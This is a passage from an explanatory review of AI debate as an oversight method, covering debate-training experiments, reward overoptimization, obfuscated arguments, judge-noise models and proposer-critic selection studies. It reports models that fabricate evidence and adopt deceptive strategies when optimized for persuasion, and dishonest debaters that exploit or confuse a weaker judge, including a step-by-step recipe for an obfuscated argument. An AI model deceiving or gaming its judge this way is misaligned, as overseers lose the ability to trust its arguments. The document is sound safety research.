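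Arnesen and colleagues ran two iterations. For the second, they sampled new debates from the model they had just trained and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They then trained the starting model again on the full set, instead of continuing to train the newer model as reinforcement learning would. The final debater was therefore one training run away from a model that imitated existing speeches.

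They also tested whether the judge's plain confidence was the best reward. Debaters trained on log-odds, the kind of reward Radhakrishnan had used, won only 42% of debates against debaters trained on plain confidence.

### A gain of four points

The ratings imply that the starting model would win 31% of its debates against an average checkpoint from the training run, and the final model 67%. In debates between the two, the final model won 82.5%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 270 points. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher for the final model than for the starting model.

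The four-point gain is about 17 questions. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, which a single debate per question could not produce even if every changed verdict had gone from wrong to right. The test must draw on more verdicts, probably from intermediate checkpoints. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the trend on these questions, but it is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on a new set.

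Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues asked the starting model which answer it would rather defend and counted a question as hard if it chose the wrong one, which it did 34% of the time. Across all checkpoints, the judge was right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones. The gain on hard questions is encouraging because better debaters helped the judge even where the model's own first choice was wrong.

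The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much more training helped the honest side. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which fits the average of 77% across checkpoints, the honest advantage would have grown from about 190 points to 230, while the debater's overall rating rose by 270. Training would then have made the model roughly 290 points better at defending correct answers and 250 points better at defending wrong ones, so most of what it learned helped it defend either side. If the gains had shifted modestly toward wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen.

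### Did the opponent make the difference?

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage comes from. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge reads them separately, and the experimenters average its two judgments. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. Both forms use the same consultant model as ordinary consultancy, trained to persuade the judge on its own.

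| Format | What the judge reads | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One consultant | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two consultants, separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Two consultants, together | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Debate leads ordinary consultancy by 9 points, but the lead shrinks to 2 points when the consultancy judge reads a case for each answer side by side. Those 2 points could come from the replies or from training against an opponent.

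A version with one speech per side separates these two explanations. Neither side can reply to the other, so debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge and differ only in training. Judge accuracy was equal for the two at the start. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant in all comparisons except those with the final consultants. Training against an opponent therefore seems to produce more useful speeches even when nobody can rebut them.

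Judge accuracy didn't improve as the consultants became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards. At that rate, its accuracy could have been much higher, unlike in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the consultants persuaded the judge so often that its accuracy had to be low.

### Quotations, transfer and rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues believe the debaters won more often because they learned to offer better evidence. The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

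More quotation is a plausible reason for the better verdicts, as in the selection experiments. Radhakrishnan's results fit this explanation, because the amount of quoted text stayed about the same during training and accuracy stayed level. The number of speeches can't explain why the two studies had different outcomes, since accuracy also rose in Arnesen and colleagues' one-speech debates. But the studies used different models, judges and training methods, and neither tested the explanation by holding the amount of quotation constant.

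If judge accuracy rose because the debaters quoted more, the gain may not continue. An 8-billion-parameter model that has only just learned to debate can still quote much more. Once it shows the judge the passages that matter, further training can make it win more often only in other ways, and those need not favour the correct side.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested the debaters and consultants with a held-out judge, an unmodified GPT-4o. Across checkpoints, the debaters' win rates with this judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the judge used in training. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The researchers conclude that the consultants may have learned the quirks of one judge, while the debaters learned arguments that work more generally.

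The contrast suggests that an opponent discourages tricks specific to one judge, but it is weaker evidence that the debaters' methods were truthful. The correlation compares win rates, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's verdicts became more accurate, and two judges from the same company may well share weaknesses. Persuaders can also become more persuasive to new judges without facing an opponent. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to persuade one larger Llama model also became more persuasive to models from the Mistral and Qwen families.

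Rebuttal seems to have done very little to protect the judge, though that is its purpose. The judge was almost as accurate with double consultancy, which allows no rebuttal, as with debate, and was as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech debates. The debaters may have rebutted each other poorly, or the judge may not have used their rebuttals. One printed transcript from the fully trained model suggests that the rebuttals were poor. In that debate, about why a family is travelling together, both debaters start their second speech by saying that the other has misinterpreted a character's words, a charge either side could make about almost any quotation.

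Newer work shows the same pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in proposer-critic debates on code and logic, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals had no effect on the quality of the verdicts. The judge in these experiments usually did well for other reasons, so the experiments barely test whether a debater can protect the judge by exposing the other side's tricks.

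### How far the result reaches

Arnesen and colleagues show that training a model to win debates, with no answer key in the reward, can make a fixed judge slightly more accurate. This is an advance on the results with selection, because the training changed the debater's weights and could have made it more misleading. The result also held with a judge that didn't automatically agree with consultants.

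This result is weak evidence about long training. The debater was much weaker than its judge except that it had access to the story, and such a small model may be unable to find exploits that a stronger one would. The loss also limited how far training could move the model from its starting point, and the second iteration restarted from that same point. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that models in all these studies were still not very good at judging or debating. He expected making debate competitive to take as much investment as developers put into reinforcement learning from human feedback.

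As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained assigned-answer debaters for longer than these two. When Kenton and colleagues reviewed earlier debate training in August 2026, they named only Radhakrishnan's and Arnesen and colleagues' experiments as having used two-answer QuALITY questions. In their own study, the model wrote its own answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in a different game, between a prover and an estimator. The agents settled on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

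The closest later experiment, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), optimized prompts without changing the model's weights. The researchers began with 35 short instructions for debaters, in seven families such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of one model followed these instructions in debates about QuALITY stories. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of nearly every family and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations, using Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes.

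In a run with the smallest model, an instruction's Elo rating and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.892, but the run had only ten test questions. The correlation also covered all seven families of instructions, including "inept persuasion", in which the researchers deliberately kept the worst performers. Including instructions that are bad at everything can produce a high correlation even if skill and accuracy are unrelated among the good ones.

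In a different run, with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The deceptive strategies had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". Because the two findings come from separate runs, we can't tell what happened to judge accuracy when deceptive strategies took the lead. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can encourage deceptive strategies.

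*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a longer run of reinforcement learning to train models to persuade, but without an opponent. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger model as the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, sent three messages, and earned reward for moving the juror toward conviction. After 100 training steps against an initially sceptical juror, fabricated claims per case had risen from about one to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two persuasion tasks they had not trained on.

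Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals, like false information and misrepresentation, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between the honest and dishonest methods. A debate would add an opponent who has the same list of evidence and is rewarded for pointing out fabrications. No one has yet measured how well such an opponent would limit fabrication over 100 steps when each side must defend an assigned answer.

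## What theory says about optimizing against a fallible judge

Without longer training runs, expectations about judge accuracy rest partly on theory. The optimistic case rests on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, improving both debaters should help the honest one more, because it gets better at finding flaws and a liar's argument always has one. They treat the claim as empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

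### How refutation is supposed to work

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can check whether one number is prime but cannot count them all. Alice states a total for the whole range and a total for each half. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 40 splits, the dispute comes down to a single number, which the judge checks. If Alice's original total is false, she loses to any opponent who can pick out a false half every time.

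Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time who hears from one powerful player can solve problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check. If two such players debate optimally, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. The result assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step.

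Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the players optimized hard against a fixed judge that did make mistakes. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. One player claimed the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They chose their moves by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, while the honest player won the debate 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine false digits succeeded.

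The dishonest players found weaknesses in the judge. They could pass off a 5 as an 8 particularly easily, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have ink. Still, the search did not overwhelm the judge, which is encouraging. But every pixel was genuine, as if debaters could only quote, so the experiment doesn't test persuasive prose, where most worrying exploits would appear.

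Arnesen and colleagues give a reason for optimism that doesn't require optimal play. They suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker next to an opponent's speech that offers evidence. Training against an opponent should therefore discourage tactics such as repetition and baseless claims, which may succeed when the judge hears only one side.

Both arguments apply less well to assigned-answer debate than to the original proposal. Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage that debaters who choose their own answers never have to lie. Assigned-answer training, in half of its debates, rewards the model for defending a false answer. Assigning false answers is a fair way to test whether honesty wins, which is why Irving and colleagues assigned a liar in their own experiment. But long training on such assignments also gives the model a lot of practice at misleading.

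Training may also fail to reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both players become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. Assigning debaters the answers they defend makes that cycle less likely because the training data still includes lies. But a debater could still forget how to answer a trick that debaters have stopped using.

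Even when each player optimizes fully, the objective may be wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a proposer that predicts a label in every round and supports it with a certificate. In one construction, the proposer has four combinations of label and certificate, and it switches when its current combination incurs a loss. This strategy is optimal for the proposer, with an expected loss of at most 1.5. But a quarter of the time it starts with a combination in which both parts are wrong and incurs no loss, so it never switches and its prediction is wrong in every round. The paper concludes that having debaters minimize their own worst-case loss does not usefully limit the number of mistakes.

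### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of Alice's claim is false. A player with unlimited computing power would know, but a real one might not. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem caused serious trouble when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is wrong.

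They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, to illustrate the problem. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, and offers a test showing that the number isn't prime and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and makes two claims: there is no factor below X, and there is no factor above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeating the process, and no debater can do that.

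The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest argument must contain an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is flawed but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. A judge who trusts long arguments until someone finds an error will accept the dishonest one, and distrusting long arguments would mean rejecting the honest one too.

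Barnes and Christiano concede that this example is too easy, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and discount the dishonest argument. They had more trouble with the physics questions. As far as they could tell, every question they studied allowed an obfuscated argument that looked no different from an honest one.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
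3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, and continue.

If the answer is wrong and each of ten independent claims has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The debater has almost certainly asserted something false but doesn't know which claim is false, so it has no private knowledge that an opponent could draw out by questioning.

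A dishonest debater needs only to assemble plausible claims, while the honest debater may need to solve a problem as hard as factoring. Making both more capable could therefore help the dishonest one more, which challenges the idea that stronger debaters make judges more accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the honest debater as doing no better than random guessing. If the honest debater had to guess which half of an argument was false at each of ten splits, it would reach the error in about one debate in a thousand.

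*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this might be common. An AI may reach an answer by a short computation that it can check itself, while a version that a person could check is too long for the AI to write out. Debate is supposed to explore only a small part of the long version, which works only if the debaters can tell where to look. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have no way to tell, people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, changes the rules to address this problem.

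Experiments on QuALITY hardly test this theory. Arguments of about 100 words supported by quotations leave little room for a long chain of claims, and a debater who has the story can usually find the passage that matters. Michael and colleagues suggest watching for obfuscated arguments in debates on harder questions, and Arnesen and colleagues say stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with such arguments. So as debaters are optimized harder, judge accuracy could rise on QuALITY but fall on long technical arguments.

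### A small model of the judge

A simple formula helps to separate the ways in which exploits could affect accuracy. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose the honest side wins with probability

P = σ((t + e_H − e_D) / s).

Here σ is the function from the preference loss above, and *t* is how much easier the correct answer is to defend. e_H and e_D are what exploits add to the honest and dishonest cases, and *s* is the judge's noise. Without exploits, and with t = 1.15 and s = 1, accuracy is 76%. This matches the earlier example of a 200-point Elo advantage for honesty, because 200 points equal 1.15 on this scale.

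| What training changes | Exploit gap (e_H − e_D) | Noise (s) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| Both sides gain the same exploit | 0 | 1 | 76% |
| Exploits also make the judge noisier | 0 | 3 | 59% |
| The dishonest side gains an extra 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 66% |
| Both of the last two changes | −0.5 | 3 | 55% |

The second row describes the commanding tone discussed earlier, where the effects cancel out. In consultancy they don't cancel, because there is no opponent using the same exploit. Suppose the judge believes a correct consultant with probability σ(t + e) and a wrong one with probability σ(−t + e). An exploit with e = 2 raises those probabilities from 76% and 24% to 96% and 70%, so accuracy drops from 76% to 63%. In debate, accuracy stays at 76% as long as both sides use the exploit.

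Debaters still have a reason to learn a trick that cancels out when both use it. If the dishonest debater uses it and the honest one doesn't, the honest side wins only 30% of the time. Each side therefore has to adopt the trick and keep using it in case the other does. Self-play reduces the risk that only one side has the trick, because one model plays both sides and is likely to learn it for both at about the same time.

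The third row is more worrying because the side with the weaker case has a reason to make the judge noisier. Raising *s* from 1 to 3 increases the dishonest side's chance of winning from 24% to 41%, without making its answer any more convincing. Irving and colleagues noticed the same incentive in Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. They suggest having the judge award graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, so that players have no reason to take gambles that lower their average score. Graded scores wouldn't be enough in this model, because confusing the judge also raises the dishonest side's average score.

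The honest side has the opposite incentive. If it can explain the dispute clearly enough to reduce *s* to 0.5, accuracy rises to 91%. Whether training helps the judge therefore depends partly on whether confusing the judge is easier than clarifying the dispute, which can't be settled by algebra. Better evidence would also help by raising *t*, but if the noise tripled, *t* would have to triple to make up for it. An obfuscated argument can be so hard to tell from an honest one that *t* is close to zero, and accuracy is then about 50% at any level of noise.

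The training reward would not reflect any of these changes. In self-play the two sides' win rates always average 50%, whether the honest side wins 91% of the debates or 55%. A developer without an answer key could see the model beating its earlier versions and still not know which row of the table applied.

### Goodhart's law, measured

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The standard measurements of this effect in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

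The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the square root of the divergence from the original model. The curves that fitted best were

selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where *R* is the gain in gold score. The values of α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α gives the early benefit of optimization and β the rate at which that benefit wears off. Some algebra shows how far the damage can go. Selection reaches its peak at d = α/2β and has lost its whole gain at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4. Beyond those points, both formulas predict a model worse than the one the developer started with.

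Gao et al. distinguish several causes, two of which matter most here. If a proxy is just the true score plus well-behaved random noise, optimization still raises the true score, but more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of the decline in the true score to optimization producing outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, and a proxy trained on them will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. By analogy, random errors by a debate judge would slow progress, while unfamiliar arguments could make the judge less accurate.

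Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data were more robust to optimization. Collecting new labels during training should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a reinforcement-learning run into *k* stages, with a new proxy for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The equivalent in debate is to keep retraining the judge, as Radhakrishnan did using known answers.

The numerical values of these curves are now mainly of historical interest, since the optimized models belonged to the GPT-3 family. Gao and his co-authors also did not cover models that actively manipulate the proxy, which is the case that matters most for debate. They did not think their models were capable of this, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were.

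*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds a limit that depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of training comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed. Once *K* passes log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks making things worse. Collecting more data raises this limit slowly, with an increase from a thousand comparisons to a million raising it by a factor of only 1.4. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters.

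For a debate judge, the counterpart of *M* would be everything it has learned about telling good arguments from bad ones, so a fixed judge would have a fixed ceiling. But neither study included an opponent. In debate, the opponent also gives the judge information about the particular case, and this information may improve as training goes on. That could raise the ceiling if the opponent finds the flaw in an argument and the judge can use what the opponent points out.

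### How much pressure sixteen samples apply

For best-of-N selection there is an exact formula for the divergence. Rank everything the model might write by score, and let *u* be the fraction of outputs that score below a given one. For a random output, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N* outputs it has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density under selection:

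D = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. If two outputs can have the same score, the formula gives an upper limit.

| Samples (N) | Divergence in nats | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | The nine-dataset study by Kenton and colleagues |
| 16 | 1.8 | Main results of Khan and colleagues |
| 32 | 2.5 | Largest setting of Khan and colleagues |
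| 8,192 | 8.0 | *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* |

These figures apply to one output. A debater in the experiments of Khan and colleagues selected an argument in each of three rounds, so its divergence could reach about 5.5 nats over a whole debate. That is still modest, and increasing it further by selection soon becomes impractical because each additional nat requires almost three times as many samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the original model, Gao and his co-authors found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

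Gao and his co-authors advise against using divergence to compare different methods, because training can change a model's style in ways that add divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The table is therefore not a safety scale. At 1.8 nats, sixteen samples cannot move a debater far from its original behaviour, but we can't infer from this how many nats of reinforcement learning would be equally harmless.

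### Is selection a good stand-in for reinforcement learning?

Readers argued about this under Khan and colleagues' announcement. One had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the researchers had trained the debaters against the judge, and thought the result generalized much less without such training. Another replied that best-of-N approximates reinforcement learning very well. The project's reply, described earlier, was between these two views, since it compared best-of-N only to moderate reinforcement learning.

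There is decent evidence that the methods are similar. Gao and his co-authors found that selection and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they compared models with the same proxy score instead of the same divergence. Reinforcement learning was somewhat worse at first but reached a higher peak. Developers can also make the two coincide on purpose. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs.

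The similarity also has a theoretical basis when training penalizes divergence from the original model. The ideal result of such training is a reweighted version of that model, in which each output's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Selection is a cruder way of reweighting the same outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that its formula fits both kinds of reweighting. But it applies both to the same 8,192 responses per question, so neither could produce a response outside that pool. The paper leaves actual training for future work.

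The comparison fails for rare behaviour, such as the earlier example of a trick that the original model would find once in a million attempts. If Khan and colleagues' debaters held one three-round debate on each of the 400 test questions, they would generate 38,400 candidate arguments in total. The trick would have about a 4% chance of appearing at all, so a test of this size would almost certainly miss it.

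Now suppose a developer trains the model to imitate its best-of-16 outputs, selects again from the new model's outputs, and repeats. If the scoring model stays the same, five rounds are equivalent to taking the best of 16⁵ samples, or about a million, and the divergence is 12.9 nats. If the trick always gets the top score, it appears in about 65% of arguments after five rounds and in practically all of them after six.

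This calculation assumes perfect imitation and unlimited samples. In practice, training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it. But a long run generates far more arguments than an evaluation does, so rare tricks have more chances to appear. A half-formed version of a trick may also receive slightly more reward, which makes better versions more likely to appear next. A penalty on divergence slows this process. A one-in-a-million trick becomes as common as everything else combined only if its reward advantage is large enough, relative to the penalty, to multiply its odds by a million, so a strong enough penalty will keep it rare. "Moderate" reinforcement learning could reasonably mean training that diverges too little to make such tricks common.

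Selection also carries nothing over from one question to the next, so a phrase that would sway the judge on all 400 questions gets no extra credit. In training, a fact about Ines and her map helps with one story, while a persuasive way of opening a speech earns reward in every debate, so training has more chances to reinforce the opening. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce more general exploits than selection, even when both reach the same average reward.

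The same mechanism can reinforce good habits, because finding the right passage and quoting it also helps a debater win on nearly every question. The trained debaters in the previous section learned both good and bad habits, quoting more in one study and pretending to concede in the other.

Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' paper, thought that human debaters who know their judge is a language model would try many strange adversarial strategies. It wouldn't have surprised him if these worked so well that persuasiveness and accuracy were no longer linked. He wouldn't count this heavily against debate, because language models of the time were much more vulnerable to such attacks than people are.

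## Selection when the debater writes its own answer

In the selection experiments described so far, the experimenters supplied both answers, so choosing among samples could only change how well a debater argued. In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes its own answer, so selection can change the answer too. A proposer that writes fifty solutions and keeps the one the judge likes best may become more or less accurate. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to forecast the results of debate training with little compute. The group applied it to the proposer and critic separately, which let it see whose improvement mattered.

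### A tree with two answers

Suppose the proposer has written two answers to a programming problem, A (correct) and B (wrong), and the critic has written two critiques of each. The judge reads each answer with each of its critiques and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Score with no critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average of the two |
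|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Without a critic, the proposer does best by submitting B. With a critic, the procedure works backwards from the end of the debate:

1. For each answer, the critic picks the critique that hurts most. This leaves A with 0.55 and B with 0.15.
2. The proposer compares those two scores and picks A, the answer that survives best.

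Each answer therefore receives real critiques before the proposer chooses one, whereas Khan and colleagues scored arguments against a placeholder opponent. If there is a rebuttal round, the procedure starts one step later, when the proposer picks its best reply to each critique.

To vary the pressure, Arcadia Alignment makes these choices probabilistic. Imagine drawing *n* answers at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If *r* is an answer's rank in the pool, with *N* the best, the chance of ending up with that answer is

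P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above the answer, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The critic follows the same rule with the ranking reversed.

In the example, a proposer that draws twice from the two answers gets the higher-scoring one three-quarters of the time. With no critic, the wrong answer, B, scores higher, so moving from one draw to two raises the proposer's average score from 0.75 to 0.775 but cuts its accuracy from 50% to 25%. If the critic also gets two draws, the correct answer, A, averages 0.575 and B only 0.30, so the proposer's accuracy rises to 75%.

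### Fifty answers and fifty critiques

The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The group also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and two other open models as judges. The 28 questions came from three sources:

- LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems with hidden tests.
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.
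- miniF2F-Lean, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The group chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts, to leave room for improvement.

For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500. Once the judge had scored them, the group could calculate the effect of any strength of selection without generating more text. The group used up to best-of-20 for the proposer and mostly best-of-10 for the critic.

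Best-of-10 moves the proposer at most 1.4 nats by the divergence formula in the previous section, about as far as selection moved the debaters in earlier experiments. Arcadia Alignment considers the objection that selection uses no more samples than a single step of reinforcement learning. It replies that one training step barely changes a model, while selection raised win rates by more than 20 percentage points and in some settings was enough to lower judge accuracy. This is a good answer for exploits that appear among fifty samples, but not for the rarer ones discussed earlier.

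### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

With no critic, selection on LiveCodeBench raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, as expected if selection favors answers that exploit the judge. On ARC-AGI-1, however, selection against the same weak judge made the proposer about 20 points more accurate.

Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and Lean. With the critic, stronger selection of the proposer's answers improved accuracy on LiveCodeBench instead of reducing it. However, some accuracy curves were beginning to bend downwards at the strongest settings, which Arcadia Alignment says may be an early sign of the proposer exploiting the judge despite the critic.

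A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose more steeply. One possible reason is that a dispute about a Lean proof often depends on whether a library theorem exists or exactly what it states. A judge that cannot run Lean has to rely on the debaters' claims about this, and the rebuttal lets the proposer speak last.

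Extra rounds also use more computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the group let the proposer think privately for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, then selected its answers without a debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean. The general pattern also held for 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only sometimes.

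### Why a harsher critic made no difference

Strengthening the critic had no measurable effect on proposer accuracy. An ordinary critic prompted to attack the answer did about as well as one that picked the most damaging of ten critiques. Selecting the rebuttals made no clear difference either.

This is less surprising given that, in this calculation, the "ordinary" critic's score for each answer is an average over all 50 critiques. In the example above, the averages already favour A by 0.60 to 0.45, so a harsher critic has nothing to correct.

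A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post separates the effect of averaging over critiques from that of choosing the harshest one, using the same number of critiques for each. Averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, but choosing the harshest added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal round. The comment also reports that averaging over debates beat majority voting, which picks the most common answer, by about 20 points.

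An invented example shows how averaging over critiques helps. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.60 on average after a critique and a wrong one scores 0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct answer scores higher only about 59% of the time with one critique per answer, but about 95% of the time when scores are averaged over fifty. In reinforcement learning, an answer may receive only one critique, but the noise partly evens out over many updates, so a long run should get some of this benefit.

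Choosing the harshest critique can even do harm if the judge believes false objections. If the two scores for answer A were changed to 0.90 and 0.10, with the low score coming from a persuasive but mistaken critique, the average would still favour A, by 0.50 to 0.45. But the scores under the harshest critiques would now favour B, by 0.15 to 0.10. A trained critic would look for that kind of objection.

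Strengthening the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, where a better critique could identify an input on which the program fails. It reduced accuracy on another question, where no critique identified such an input. The strongest critique for that question listed three supposed flaws and worked through two inputs, both of which the program handled correctly.

Even the successes may rest on faulty arguments. In one printed example, the program uses a formula for the expected number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a hub with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, described the match as a coincidence, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critique gave 4, called the formula wrong, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. The correct value is 5, since the first move reaches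 one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The formula is wrong, but so is the strong critique's figure, which the judge accepted. A similar arithmetic error could presumably lead the judge to reject a correct program.

### How much the forecast can bear

The null result on critic selection is weak because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger. Best-of-10 from a pool of 50 puts 18% of the weight on the harshest critique and 65% on the harshest five, so the result depends on very few critiques. With only ten LiveCodeBench questions, the confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the small gain from a stronger critic was real. Arcadia Alignment concludes that it cannot tell from its data whether strengthening the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. It suggests a benefit might appear on harder questions, or once the proposer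 is optimized enough to exploit an ordinary critic.

That second possibility matters most for training. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary reinforcement-learning runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. The two results are compatible because a proposer choosing from fifty existing answers can only use the weaknesses in the critic that those answers happen to exploit, while a proposer in training can keep looking for new ones.

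The judge was also unusually restricted: it had to answer "yes" or "no" in a single token, without reasoning first. The procedure needs a finely graded score, and the group used the probability of "yes". On LiveCodeBench, they also let the judge reason and averaged eight of its verdicts per transcript. The conclusions about critics and rebuttals stayed the same, but the proposer trained without a critic was more accurate than it had been under the single-token judge. Some of the damage in the original no-critic condition therefore came from not letting the judge reason.

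The debaters also had no hidden reasoning, which probably made the critic look worse than it would in practice. It had to start arguing before it had found a flaw, so it often raised several objections, found while writing that they were mistaken, and only then reached a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic with hidden reasoning could discard the mistaken objections before the judge saw them, but it could also use that reasoning to work out what would sway the judge.

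### Selecting the speeches and keeping the answer

Arcadia Alignment measured the proposer's accuracy, whereas Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026) measured the judge's. Elasky and Nakasako's debaters also wrote their own answers, but selection applied only to the speeches, with each debater keeping the highest-scoring of four. The debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, each judged by a smaller model from the same family.

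The clearest gain came on ARC-AGI puzzles when one GPT-5-mini proposer faced a critic. Selection raised judge accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The Qwen models showed a similar gain for debate relative to consultancy on these puzzles. On programming problems in the same format, selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate, by about 2 points for both model families.

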